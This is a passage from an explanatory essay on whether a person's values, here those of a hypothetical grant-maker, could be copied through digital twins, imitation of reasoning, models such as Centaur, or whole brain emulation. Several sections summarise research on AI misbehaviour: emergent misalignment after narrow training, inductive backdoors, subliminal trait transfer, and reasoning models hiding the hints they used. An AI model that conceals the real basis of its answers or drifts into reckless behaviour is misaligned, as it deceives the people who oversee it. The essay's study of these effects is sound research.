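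They then looked only at how each person differed from the average. Suppose people rate rural clinics at 60 out of 100 on average, and Rosa rates them at 90. If she would average 88 over many repeated ratings, then 2 of her 30 extra points are noise and 28 are stable. If 5 of those 28 points come from her rating every kind of project higher than other people do, the other 23 are specific to rural clinics. Ahn and colleagues call this last part the *person-by-item signal*.

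In the Twin-2K-500 data, 38.8% of the variation in people's differences from the average was noise, 6.4% came from their general tendency to give high or low answers, and 54.8% was the person-by-item signal. The copies recovered about a tenth of that signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so noise does not explain most of what the copies missed.

Much of what is distinctive about Rosa's values, which matters most in close decisions, would be in the person-by-item signal.

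Some of the missing information is probably already in the records used to build the twins. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard statistical formula to those records. It explained 15.4% of the variation in people's differences from the average on the Twin-2K-500 questions, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The formula had the advantage of using other people's answers to the question it was predicting, but it still captured information in the records that the model had not used.

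Training a model on human answers can improve its predictions on familiar questions without improving them on new ones. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of individual differences in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies that its developers had held back. A different model without this training explained 1.8% in the held-back studies. The change from familiar studies to new ones is far smaller than the change in Rosa's job, yet it eliminated the benefit of the training.

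These results are less encouraging than Park and colleagues' later ones, perhaps partly because Park and colleagues used a newer model and had both interviews and surveys for each person. Their best copies also used answers from the same survey that supplied the test questions, so the test was fairly close to the training material.

Other work supports the more cautious reading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concludes from tests on personality questionnaires that a low average error is not in itself evidence of individualised behaviour. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) requires only that a similar person could have behaved as the digital twin does. That may be good enough for market research, but not for the trustees, who could hire someone similar to Rosa.

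### Moral and political views

Political views may be easier to copy than most other things about a person. Ahn and colleagues found that the copies recovered about 24% of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for various policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. For each test, they built copies of 500 people from background facts and answers given before 2023, then compared the copies' answers with the same people's later ones. The overall spread of the copies' answers was closest to that of the real answers on topics such as family, religion, and politics and values.

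Predicting individuals was much harder. Given no information about the person, one model matched 47.8% of answers on the panel's regular surveys. It matched 53.1% when given the person's background, a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The copies were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. Rosa, who once walked away from a project that met all her criteria, may well be one of them.

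Peng and colleagues found that twins distinguished between people less accurately on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. In Toubia and colleagues' study, about 45% of the participants supported more deportations, but 74% of the twins opposed them. About 45% of the participants, compared with 4% of the twins, refused a hypothetical vaccine that has a 5% chance of killing the patient but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. If Rosa thought it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, a copy could easily lose that view.

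With the newer model, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, but the copies were still too ideologically consistent. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among copies built from demographic facts, and 0.38 among the best-informed copies. If Rosa is a devout churchgoer who funds contraception, her copy may drift towards a more familiar combination of beliefs.

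What people say they value may also be a poor guide to what they do. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, choosing, for example, how much to share with someone else. Interviews and surveys did not make the copies more accurate about these choices, and no copy built from a description of the person was more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake, as both will be in Rosa's new job.

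### Copies that friends question

A long record of private messages shows how someone behaves when no researcher is asking questions. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to build several copies of one volunteer from ten years of the volunteer's messages, about 73,000 of them. The volunteer also answered 60 questions, half of them everyday and half about opinions. Seven friends of at least three years and five strangers who had read a short profile then ranked the volunteer's answers and the copies' answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

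The strangers ranked one copy's answers above the real ones, but the friends ranked the real answers first most often. Training the model on the messages mainly helped it match the volunteer's style, while looking up relevant old messages helped more with opinions. The copies that did both came closest.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big or small cities. The volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The copy with the best-ranked answer also preferred big cities, but its reason was that small cities are too slow. The two reasons lead to different choices if someone offers the volunteer a job in a small town full of interesting strangers. A copy of Rosa could be wrong in the same way about why she funds rural clinics.

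In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a copy of one member of their team from ten years of personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the real person and the copy for up to ten minutes, then guessed which was which. Thirteen guessed correctly. In another version of the test, the copy replaced the real person, and a friend tried to impersonate that person. Seven of ten judges mistook the copy for the real person.

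Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the judges may still have been able to tell the copy from the person. Thirteen correct guesses out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The game also gives players a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and bans personal questions that would give the answer away. It tests whether a copy sounds like the person in conversation, and a copy could do that without sharing many of the person's values.

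### What fills the gaps in a record

When a person's record doesn't contain an answer, the copy's answer depends on the underlying language model. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model has learned to simulate many characters, and further training makes one of them more prominent. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) reports that training a model on narrow or harmless facts about a figure can lead it to adopt the rest of that figure's persona.

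This may not help the trustees, because Rosa isn't famous and a model can hardly fill in the rest of a person it has never read about. Given a few hundred facts about her, it might fill the gaps with the nearest familiar character, such as the cautious charity director of many newspaper profiles. The result would be coherent and plausible, so her colleagues might not notice the substitution for some time.

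Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers on a broader test from 0% to 40.7%, and also made it less honest. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*, and training on insecure code can cause it too. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 21%.

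One explanation that fits the persona account is that training makes the model more like a character who would give reckless advice, and that character is reckless about other things too. But the effect is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. So what spreads seems to depend on the original model as well as the new examples.

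Rosa's files include her mistakes, so if she approved some reckless grants when she was tired, a copy might become reckless more generally. But the financial data in the experiment was deliberately risky, and a few mistakes in a mostly sound record may have a much weaker effect.

### Traits that pass between models

In *subliminal learning*, one model picks up a trait from another by training on data unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction, and ask the student for its favourite animal.

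In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in as many as 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves.

This can happen when the teacher and the student start from the same base model or closely matched ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher favours wolves because its internal settings differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d. Let g describe how strongly each setting affects the model's output on a list of numbers. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, the sum of each setting's difference multiplied by its effect.

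A training step that reduces this gap changes the student's settings by a small positive multiple of (g·d)g. The overlap of that change with d is the same multiple of (g·d)<sup>2</sup>, which can't be negative. So when the student learns the numbers, its settings tend to move in the teacher's direction, and it may also acquire the liking for wolves. If the student's settings were arranged differently, its g would have no particular relation to d, and there would be no reason to expect this. The argument is only approximate for Nief and colleagues' experiments, because their teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change in its settings.

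The effect also depends on the training method and the text around the question. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to the model, but not when they trained all of the model's parameters. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the 50.4% fell to about 13%.

Rosa and a language model share no such starting point. Her brain grew from human genes and changed over decades of living in a body, raising two sons and working. The model began as random numbers, which its developers adjusted until it could predict text. Nothing in the model is likely to correspond to whatever in Rosa's brain makes her care about rural clinics. Training it on her letters can teach it what the letters contain, but there is no reason to expect her other traits to transfer the way the liking for wolves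 did.

The model does have something in common with Rosa, because people wrote most of its training text. That is probably why the twins are fairly good at predicting what most people would answer. But this makes the model resemble people in general, and to fill the gaps in Rosa's record, the copy would need to resemble her specifically.

By the same reasoning, someone who trained under Rosa, or a copy that started from an emulation of another human brain, would have an advantage over a language model because each would already share much of her structure. The analogy is loose, since any two human brains differ in many details. Subliminal learning is also fragile, so even an identical starting point doesn't reliably fill the gaps.

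### Rebuilding a person from records alone

Some people hope to go further and recover a whole person from what they wrote, said and did, with no brain scan. The online essay *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* mentions a suggestion to upload someone by predicting the important decisions of a possible person. The idea is attractive because records are easy to collect and a good one rules out many possible people. An AI that understood people much better than today's models could presumably rule out more.

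However, records hold far less information than brains. Guo and colleagues' volunteer left about 1.16 million word fragments in ten years of messages. Even if each fragment carried 17 bits of information, enough to pick one from about 130,000 possibilities, the whole archive would hold about 20 million bits. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each synapse in a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take 10<sup>14</sup> bits, five million times as many. A huge number of different brains could have produced the same messages.

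A defender of the proposal could reasonably answer that an imitation doesn't need every synapse, because much of a brain's organisation is common to all people and a person's values may depend on a small part of the rest. But the builders would then have to get the common part from somewhere else. At present that would have to be a language model, which would bring its own tendencies.

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes a different plan, which might eventually provide a better starting point: simulating the development of a nervous system from the beginning, working up from chemistry to proteins to cells. The essay calls this very speculative, and the plan aims to produce a simulated human, not a particular person. Even with Rosa's own genes, the result would be more like an identical twin who had never met her sons or visited a clinic. Builders would still have to use her records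 to turn that twin into Rosa.

More basically, the record may not contain the values that matter in the new job. Ahn and colleagues found that the best guide to someone's answer was their own earlier answer to the same question, but Rosa has no earlier answer about how to spend a thousand times her old budget. More of the same record may not help much either. When Guo and colleagues gave their best copy more years of messages, its wording became more like the volunteer's until it had about eight years' worth, then stopped improving.

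The builders could compare several reconstructions to see how much the record leaves undetermined, much as ThriftyDAgger compares several policies. But reconstructions built from the same language model might all fill a gap in the record with the same error.

On present evidence, a reconstruction of Rosa from records alone would probably seem plausible and share her better-known opinions and many values that most people hold. The trustees would have little reason to trust it on questions she had never considered. But Rosa hasn't retired yet, so they can still ask her some of those questions. They would probably learn more from a few weeks of giving her made-up cases than from another ten years of ordinary grant files.

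## Copying how a person reasons and learns

When the trustees put made-up cases to Rosa, they can also ask her to explain her answers. Her explanations would help them build a copy at the cognitive grain, which is meant to match her beliefs, goals and concepts, the steps of her reasoning and the way she learns.

Suppose Rosa refuses to pay for a large hospital because the district couldn't afford the nurses once the grant ended. The files record only the refusal, so a model of her decisions might learn a dislike of hospitals, of large grants or of that district. A model of her reasoning would contain her goal (care that lasts), her belief about the district's budget and the inference that connects them. It could still check who would pay the nurses if a government asked for a billion pounds, a request unlike any in the files.

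Reasoning also applies to more cases than examples do. If Rosa weighs ten yes-or-no considerations, they can combine in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, and her files may contain only a few hundred of them. A copy that has learned the ten considerations and how she weighs them can judge the other combinations too. But that isn't enough if the new job raises an eleventh consideration, such as whether an AI wrote the application to flatter its reader. The copy would then need whatever Rosa would use to notice the flattery and decide how much it matters.

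### Training on thoughts and justifications

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent to imitate thoughts as well as actions. The agent moves around a simulated grid of rooms and follows instructions such as fetching an object from behind a locked door. One part of the model takes in the instruction and the agent's surroundings and writes a short thought, such as a plan to open the blue door. Another part chooses the next action from that thought and the surroundings. The training penalty has a term for each:

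−ln π(a | s, thought) − α ln π(thought | s)

Here α is the weight given to matching the thoughts. The agent learned faster than one trained by ordinary behaviour cloning, and its lead grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. Hu and Clune could also have the system halt the agent before it carried out a forbidden action stated in its thoughts.

Arbital's *Imitation and justification* makes a similar proposal for the board game Go. A ladder is a chase that captures a group of stones unless another stone lies in its path. Good players often see how a ladder would end and don't play it out, so a learner that only watches their moves may never see one. The learner can make sense of a move if the player explains that the stone is there to break a ladder. The AI therefore learns to produce each move with a justification, and discards the justification before playing.

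A distinguisher can also use the justifications to mark down a complicated action that serves no goal the person would claim to have. Arbital extends the idea to arguments in which one AI proposes and justifies an action and another criticises it. A person sometimes takes either role, and the AIs learn to argue as the person does. Rosa's deputy could play the critic, which would bring out considerations that Rosa would never have thought to mention. The main difficulty is that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem.

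### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Hu and Clune used a program to solve the tasks and translated its plans into sentences, rather than recording a person's thoughts. The thoughts in their data therefore did lead to the actions. If Rosa explained her actions, her explanations might not match the thoughts that led to them.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes how shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked why. Rosa may likewise sincerely say that she chose a clinic for its low costs when she actually chose it because its director had trained at her old university.

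A copy trained on her decisions and explanations could learn to favour the university while explaining its choices in terms of costs. A copy that followed her stated reasons would stop favouring the university, and so would fail the same-choice standard. But if she wishes she could stop favouring the university, that copy might do better than she does on the endorsement standard. The trustees would have to decide which copy they wanted.

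Language models have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time.

Training a model to write Rosa's reasons can make this worse, because the penalty only measures whether the words match hers. Even in Thought Cloning, the part that chooses actions also receives information about the surroundings, so it could end up choosing them without using the thought. The builders can check whether the thought affects the action by editing the thought. If a copy writes that a clinic costs too much, and still rejects the clinic after someone changes the sentence to say it is cheap, the sentence probably had little effect on the decision.

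*Cognitive Emulation* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) sets out a proposal by Conjecture, an AI company in London, to build systems whose reasoning people can follow from the start. The systems would use as little "magic" as possible, their term for computation that nobody understands. They would solve problems by human-like steps, with human-like abilities and failings, so people would have a fair idea of what they could do and where they would go wrong.

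The proposal doesn't aim to copy any particular person, but the trustees could ask for a version that reasoned as Rosa does. They could then check each step instead of trusting an explanation written afterwards. However, Rosa can't break all her judgements into steps, such as when she senses that a director is hiding something. If the builders used a trained network to reproduce this, the trustees couldn't check that part of the reasoning. A system that reasons like a human could also have bad aims, as a swindler does.

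### Sharing a person's concepts

A person's honest explanation does little to help a copy that understands the words differently. If Rosa says she won't fund research that exploits people, the copy needs to know which new cases she would count as exploitation.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied this through judgements of similarity. Two minds or systems have high *representational alignment* if they agree about which things are alike. The paper assumes that a learner predicts the value of a new action from the values of similar actions it already knows about. In the simplest case, with two known actions that are equally similar to the new one, the prediction is

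c(y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>) / (1 + b)

where y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are the scores of the known actions, c is their similarity to the new action and b is their similarity to each other.

Suppose Rosa scores drug trials on prisoners and on soldiers under orders at −30 each, with 0 as neutral, and an applicant then proposes a trial on refugees in exchange for shelter. If the similarity of the refugee case to each of the other two (c) is 0.6, and the similarity of those two to each other (b) is 0.5, the predicted score is 0.6 × (−60)/1.5 = −24. A copy that set c to 0.1 would predict −4 and treat the trial as nearly harmless. An equally large mistake about b, setting it to 0, would give −36, which is closer to the right answer and errs on the side of caution. Wynn and colleagues found more generally that errors in matching new cases to old ones do more damage than errors in comparing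 old cases with each other.

They then tested the idea on human judgements. People rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from a range of language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program. For 1,000 steps, the program chose among 25 of the actions and received a score based on the human ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

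While learning, programs with more human-like similarity judgements took fewer actions that people had rated below 50. They also chose better among the unfamiliar actions. The results were broadly similar for ten kinds of value, including fairness and honesty. Wynn and colleagues also scrambled the similarities by varying amounts in more than 2,300 simulated runs. When a program's similarity judgements fell below a certain level of agreement with people's, it did worse than a program that ignored similarity.

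This supports copying Rosa's concepts as well as her choices, but the human scores were averages over 20 raters, all English speakers from the United States. The one exception among the ten was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like concepts gave no significant advantage on unfamiliar actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on the individual. The same may be true of the views that set Rosa apart from other people. Wynn and colleagues leave for later work whether matching one person's concepts would help a program learn that person's values.

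### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, the largest attempt to model human thinking in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychological experiments and rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, everything the participant saw and every response. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Much of it concerns learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

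They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the responses. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small addition equal to 0.15% of its size. Training counted only errors in predicting the words that recorded a human choice. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had kept out of its training data, and on experiments that differed from those in its training. In the *two-step task*, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to a certain planet, then look for treasure there. Their choices show whether they plan ahead or just repeat whatever was last rewarded. One test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another added a third slot machine to a task that had used two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out.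 The table gives the average penalty for each response, where lower is better. Psychologists built each of the specialised models for a particular kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
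| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama. Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in six other kinds of experiment it had not trained on, including moral decisions and economic games.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans. In one set of scans, 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task. The researchers fitted a formula to predict activity in each region of a person's brain from the numbers inside Centaur at each stage of the task. These predictions were consistently better than those based on Llama. In a second set, five people read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny there, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all the model's layers.

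It is surprising that training Centaur on choices alone would improve its match with brain activity. But a better match doesn't show that Centaur and the brain reach their choices in the same way, since both have to keep track of the same spaceships and rewards.

### What the critics tested

The Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. Others tried to find out what its predictions depended on.

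In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or deleted everything except the person's past choices. Someone told to always answer J would do so, but Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, and it still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the past choices, it beat them on two of the four. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu likewise found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices.

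Centaur's predictions were worse in every altered condition than with the full text, so these tests don't show that it ignores the task. In a follow-up, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) used smaller models trained on the same data and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains when part of the text is missing. With two options, guessing gives a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a model's penalty is 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, it keeps (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or 84%, of its advantage.

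The average over 27 experiments was 84% when the researchers removed the instructions. When they also replaced what people saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did slightly worse than guessing. This drop is the best reply to the objection that such models rely on patterns of past choices. It largely doesn't answer Liu and Ding's point about instructions, which matters to the trustees because if they tell a copy of Rosa that its budget is now a thousand times larger, they need it to take that in.

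Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than generating a whole series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapped after 50 turns. A person notices after a few losses and switches machines. A model that simply predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on nearly every turn, because once the person has switched, it predicts the new machine. If the model has to play by itself, it may never switch.

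Centaur predicted people's choices in this task well, but when it played on from its own choices, some runs never adapted to the swap. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play from its own choices, on a task with two slot machines, and reported that it scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that on the same task, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. The two groups used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. Rosa's copy would have to act on the results of its own past decisions, so letting the model play from its own choices is a more relevant test than having it predict people's choices.

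Other critics checked whether Centaur has human limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes this to the absence of even the most basic constraints on human thinking.

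Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether Centaur needed its training on human choices. On the two-step task, they report that other language models, given only a description of the task's structure, fit human choices almost as well as Centaur, and that models without its special training could match brain activity to a similar degree. They call it a fallacy to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like results. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that a system like Centaur could probably model any sufficiently regular data, whether or not it came from people.

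In later work on post-training, Binz and colleagues estimated that Centaur outperformed the original model on unfamiliar tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each new experiment and reports that theories built on the simulated data can generalise to people. These results suggest that Centaur has learned something that carries over to new tasks, but they do not show that it reasons as people do.

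Oh and Gobet think such models can estimate how predictable behaviour is, but only in the kinds of experiment in the training data. They don't think the models explain how people choose. All fourteen of their trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. They also point out that nobody in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment. A model trained on it can learn how people in general behave in many situations, but not how one person's choices in different situations are related, which a copy of Rosa would need to learn.

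### A copy that stops learning, or learns differently

Suppose the builders overcome all this, and on Rosa's last day their copy reasons exactly as she does. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the copy would still be only a snapshot of her. A person who takes on an unfamiliar job understands it much better after a year. Byrnes doubts that training on what a person says and does can capture the process that produces this improvement.

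Byrnes draws a comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Another network can easily learn to choose the moves that AlphaZero would choose at a given stage of its development. Byrnes asks whether a network shown every stage from beginner to grandmaster could then keep improving by itself, to a level far above any human player. He is confident that it could not, because AlphaZero improved by playing millions of games and using a procedure to learn from them, and the moves don't contain that procedure.

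The builders could instead add their own learning procedure, but the copy would then no longer be a pure imitation. Byrnes imagines an AI that learns to play *Pac-Man* from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then trains itself to get a higher score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

Even a harmless difference in learning can make the copy's decisions diverge from Rosa's. Suppose both rate a new kind of clinic at 50 out of 100 and would stop funding it below 40, so that no test of their decisions on the first day could tell them apart. The first year's results merit a rating of only 20. Rosa moves a fifth of the way towards new evidence, to 44, and keeps funding the clinics. The copy moves two-fifths of the way, to 38, and stops. Rosa would have seen the clinics improve after that, but the copy never finds out because it is no longer funding them.

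Wyeth replies that a good enough imitation of a person should also learn, because people do. He would train the imitator over much longer periods, so that it learned to respond to a year's experience as the person would. This is right in principle, because if the "situation" in Rosa's policy includes everything that has happened to her so far, a copy that matches the policy in every situation must also match her learning. Coverage is again a problem, however, since her career supplies only one long history. Wyeth admits that imitation isn't yet faithful enough for his plan, but he expects the obstacles to be much like those developers already face in getting language models to learn continually.

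He also thinks that a future imitator could continue AlphaZero's improvement if it could play about as many games. The essayist Gwern Branwen describes how a language model might do this. It would write out possible moves and the resulting positions, use these to improve its estimate of the current position, and then train on the improved estimate. Byrnes has no particular objection to this method, but regards it as another learning system that someone would have to add. He thinks the way to get an AI that learns like a human is to work out how the brain learns and build that in.

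The trustees could avoid the problem by freezing the copy, as Cohen suggested, and accepting that it will never get better at the new job. Or they could bring Rosa back every few months to review its decisions. That would keep the copy close to her, but Rosa would learn about the new job only from those visits, and she might have judged things differently if she had been doing it full-time.

### Training on brain recordings

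In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain, and perhaps other bodily measurements, along with the situations the person faced and the actions they took, to make those actions easier to predict. He accepts Yudkowsky's warning that a system trained to predict a person may come to contain something more capable than that person, but notes that if the person's actions were fully determined by what the system already knew, predicting them would be no harder than simulating them. Brain recordings would bring the imitator closer to knowing that much.

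The recordings could make the task too easy. One made a tenth of a second before Rosa clicks "refuse" may already contain her decision, so the imitator could learn to extract it without modelling how she reached it. Wyeth would therefore supply older and older recordings as training went on. Given one from ten minutes before the click, the imitator would have to work out how her thinking developed in between. He hopes that the easiest way to do this is to simulate her, and that a simulation would generalise to new tasks for the same reason her brain does.

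He would train the imitator from scratch, so it probably wouldn't start out much more capable than the person even if the other precautions fell short. A large language model already has abilities that Rosa lacks. The plan alone doesn't answer Byrnes's objection. Recordings ten minutes old would teach the imitator how Rosa's thoughts unfold over ten minutes. Wyeth says running the copy safely for a long time would require a good theory of how systems generalise while they continue to learn.

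He says the biggest obstacle is separating Rosa from her surroundings. If the phone rings during those ten minutes, what she does next depends on who is calling. The imitator would then have to predict the caller as well as Rosa, and it could end up modeling her whole surroundings. To prevent this, the data must include every outside influence on her, so that only Rosa is left to predict. Wyeth says this would take a very carefully constructed environment, and he doesn't know how difficult that would be. Rosa might have to spend months working in a room where instruments recorded every email, voice and interruption that reached her, and she might not make decisions there quite as she does in her office.

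## Copying the brain

Someone who copied Rosa's brain would not need to work out how she thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation mainly requires a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that change its state. For example, if rhythmic activity across the brain helps bind ideas together, a correct model of the neurons will produce that activity even if no one knew it was important. Similarly, the builders could copy Rosa's concern for rural clinics without finding it in her brain.

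This is the main attraction of copying a person at the level of neurons. An emulation might even keep her reason for walking away from the project that met all her criteria, although nobody asked her about it. But the builders have to decide how much detail to copy, because they cannot track every atom.

### Scale separation

A brain emulation can leave out the finest details only if the brain has scale separation. When two kinds of process differ enough in size, speed or energy, the larger one may not depend on the details of the smaller one. For example, a computer chip might treat any voltage below half a volt as a 0 and anything higher as a 1. If the voltage drifts from 0.1 to 0.2, countless electrons move differently but the bit is still 0, so an emulator can track the bits and ignore the electrons. A turbulent fluid has no such gap between scales, so predicting its large eddies reliably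 requires simulating the small ones too.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have a gap. A simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals and changes its strength might replace all the chemistry inside it. At a smaller scale, the concentration of a chemical might matter but not the position of each molecule. They think it less likely that builders could model small groups of neurons without modeling each neuron. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no gap at any usable scale.

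The trustees also need to ask which behavior the omitted details are irrelevant to, and over what period. Suppose a slow chemical process affects moods and learning but has little effect on the next few seconds of thought. A model without it might discuss an application sensibly for a minute, yet care about different things after a year. So the trustees need scale separation to hold for Rosa's values for as long as the copy will work, which is a stronger condition than a fluent conversation requires.

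### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels at which someone could model a brain. They adapted the list from one that John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions, connected as in any human |
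| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
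| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where they are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models near the top of the table require much more understanding and a few very complicated facts, such as the content of a thought. Models near the bottom require much more computing power and an enormous number of simple facts, such as the type and position of each molecule. The copy of Rosa's reasoning built from interviews would be at roughly level 1. Level 2 uses a map of connections that is the same for the whole species, so it would leave out most of what distinguishes her from other people.

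In an informal poll, workshop participants tended to favour levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought capturing a particular individual would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer to include all the effects of ion channels, proteins and chance events at synapses. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5.

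These were expert guesses about what a working brain requires, and the poll had no question about values. Levels 5 and 6 include much of the chemistry that adjusts how strongly neurons respond to each other. It seems plausible that this chemistry has more effect on what Rosa cares about than on whether she can add up a budget. If so, a level detailed enough to produce a competent grant-maker might be too coarse to preserve Rosa's values.

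### Success criteria and values

The roadmap also sets out criteria for success, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The next is a *functional* emulation, which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A *species generic* emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An *individual* emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. The last three criteria are that the emulation can fill a social role, has conscious experiences like the original's, and is a continuation of the original person.

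None of these criteria is about values. A generic emulation could have any values that a human can have. An emulation that can do Rosa's job might do it ruthlessly. The criteria for consciousness and personal identity do not guarantee the same values either, since people can stay conscious and remain the same person while coming to want very different things.

The individual criterion is the closest to what the trustees need, but they would need a stricter version. The emulation would have to care about the same things as Rosa and weigh them against one another as she does, including in situations like those of the new job. It would also have to change with experience as she would. The generic criterion requires a human capacity for learning and long-term adaptation, but not that of a particular person.

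If the builders model the brain at a level of detail where scale separation holds for values, a good enough scan and model would meet this stricter criterion even if no one tested for it. If they are unsure about the level, meeting the earlier criteria is only weak evidence that the emulation has kept her values, because an emulation too coarse to preserve them could still sleep, wake and talk normally.

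*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* comes a little closer to what the trustees need. It rates models on whether they behave correctly in unfamiliar situations and whether they learn over seconds, days or years. It also sets a minimum standard for an emulation, which includes a complete and verified map of the connections, synapses that can grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of chemical signals. It stresses that a model could meet this standard and still be unfaithful. Questions about preserving a personality are outside its scope.

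### The same rhythm from different circuits

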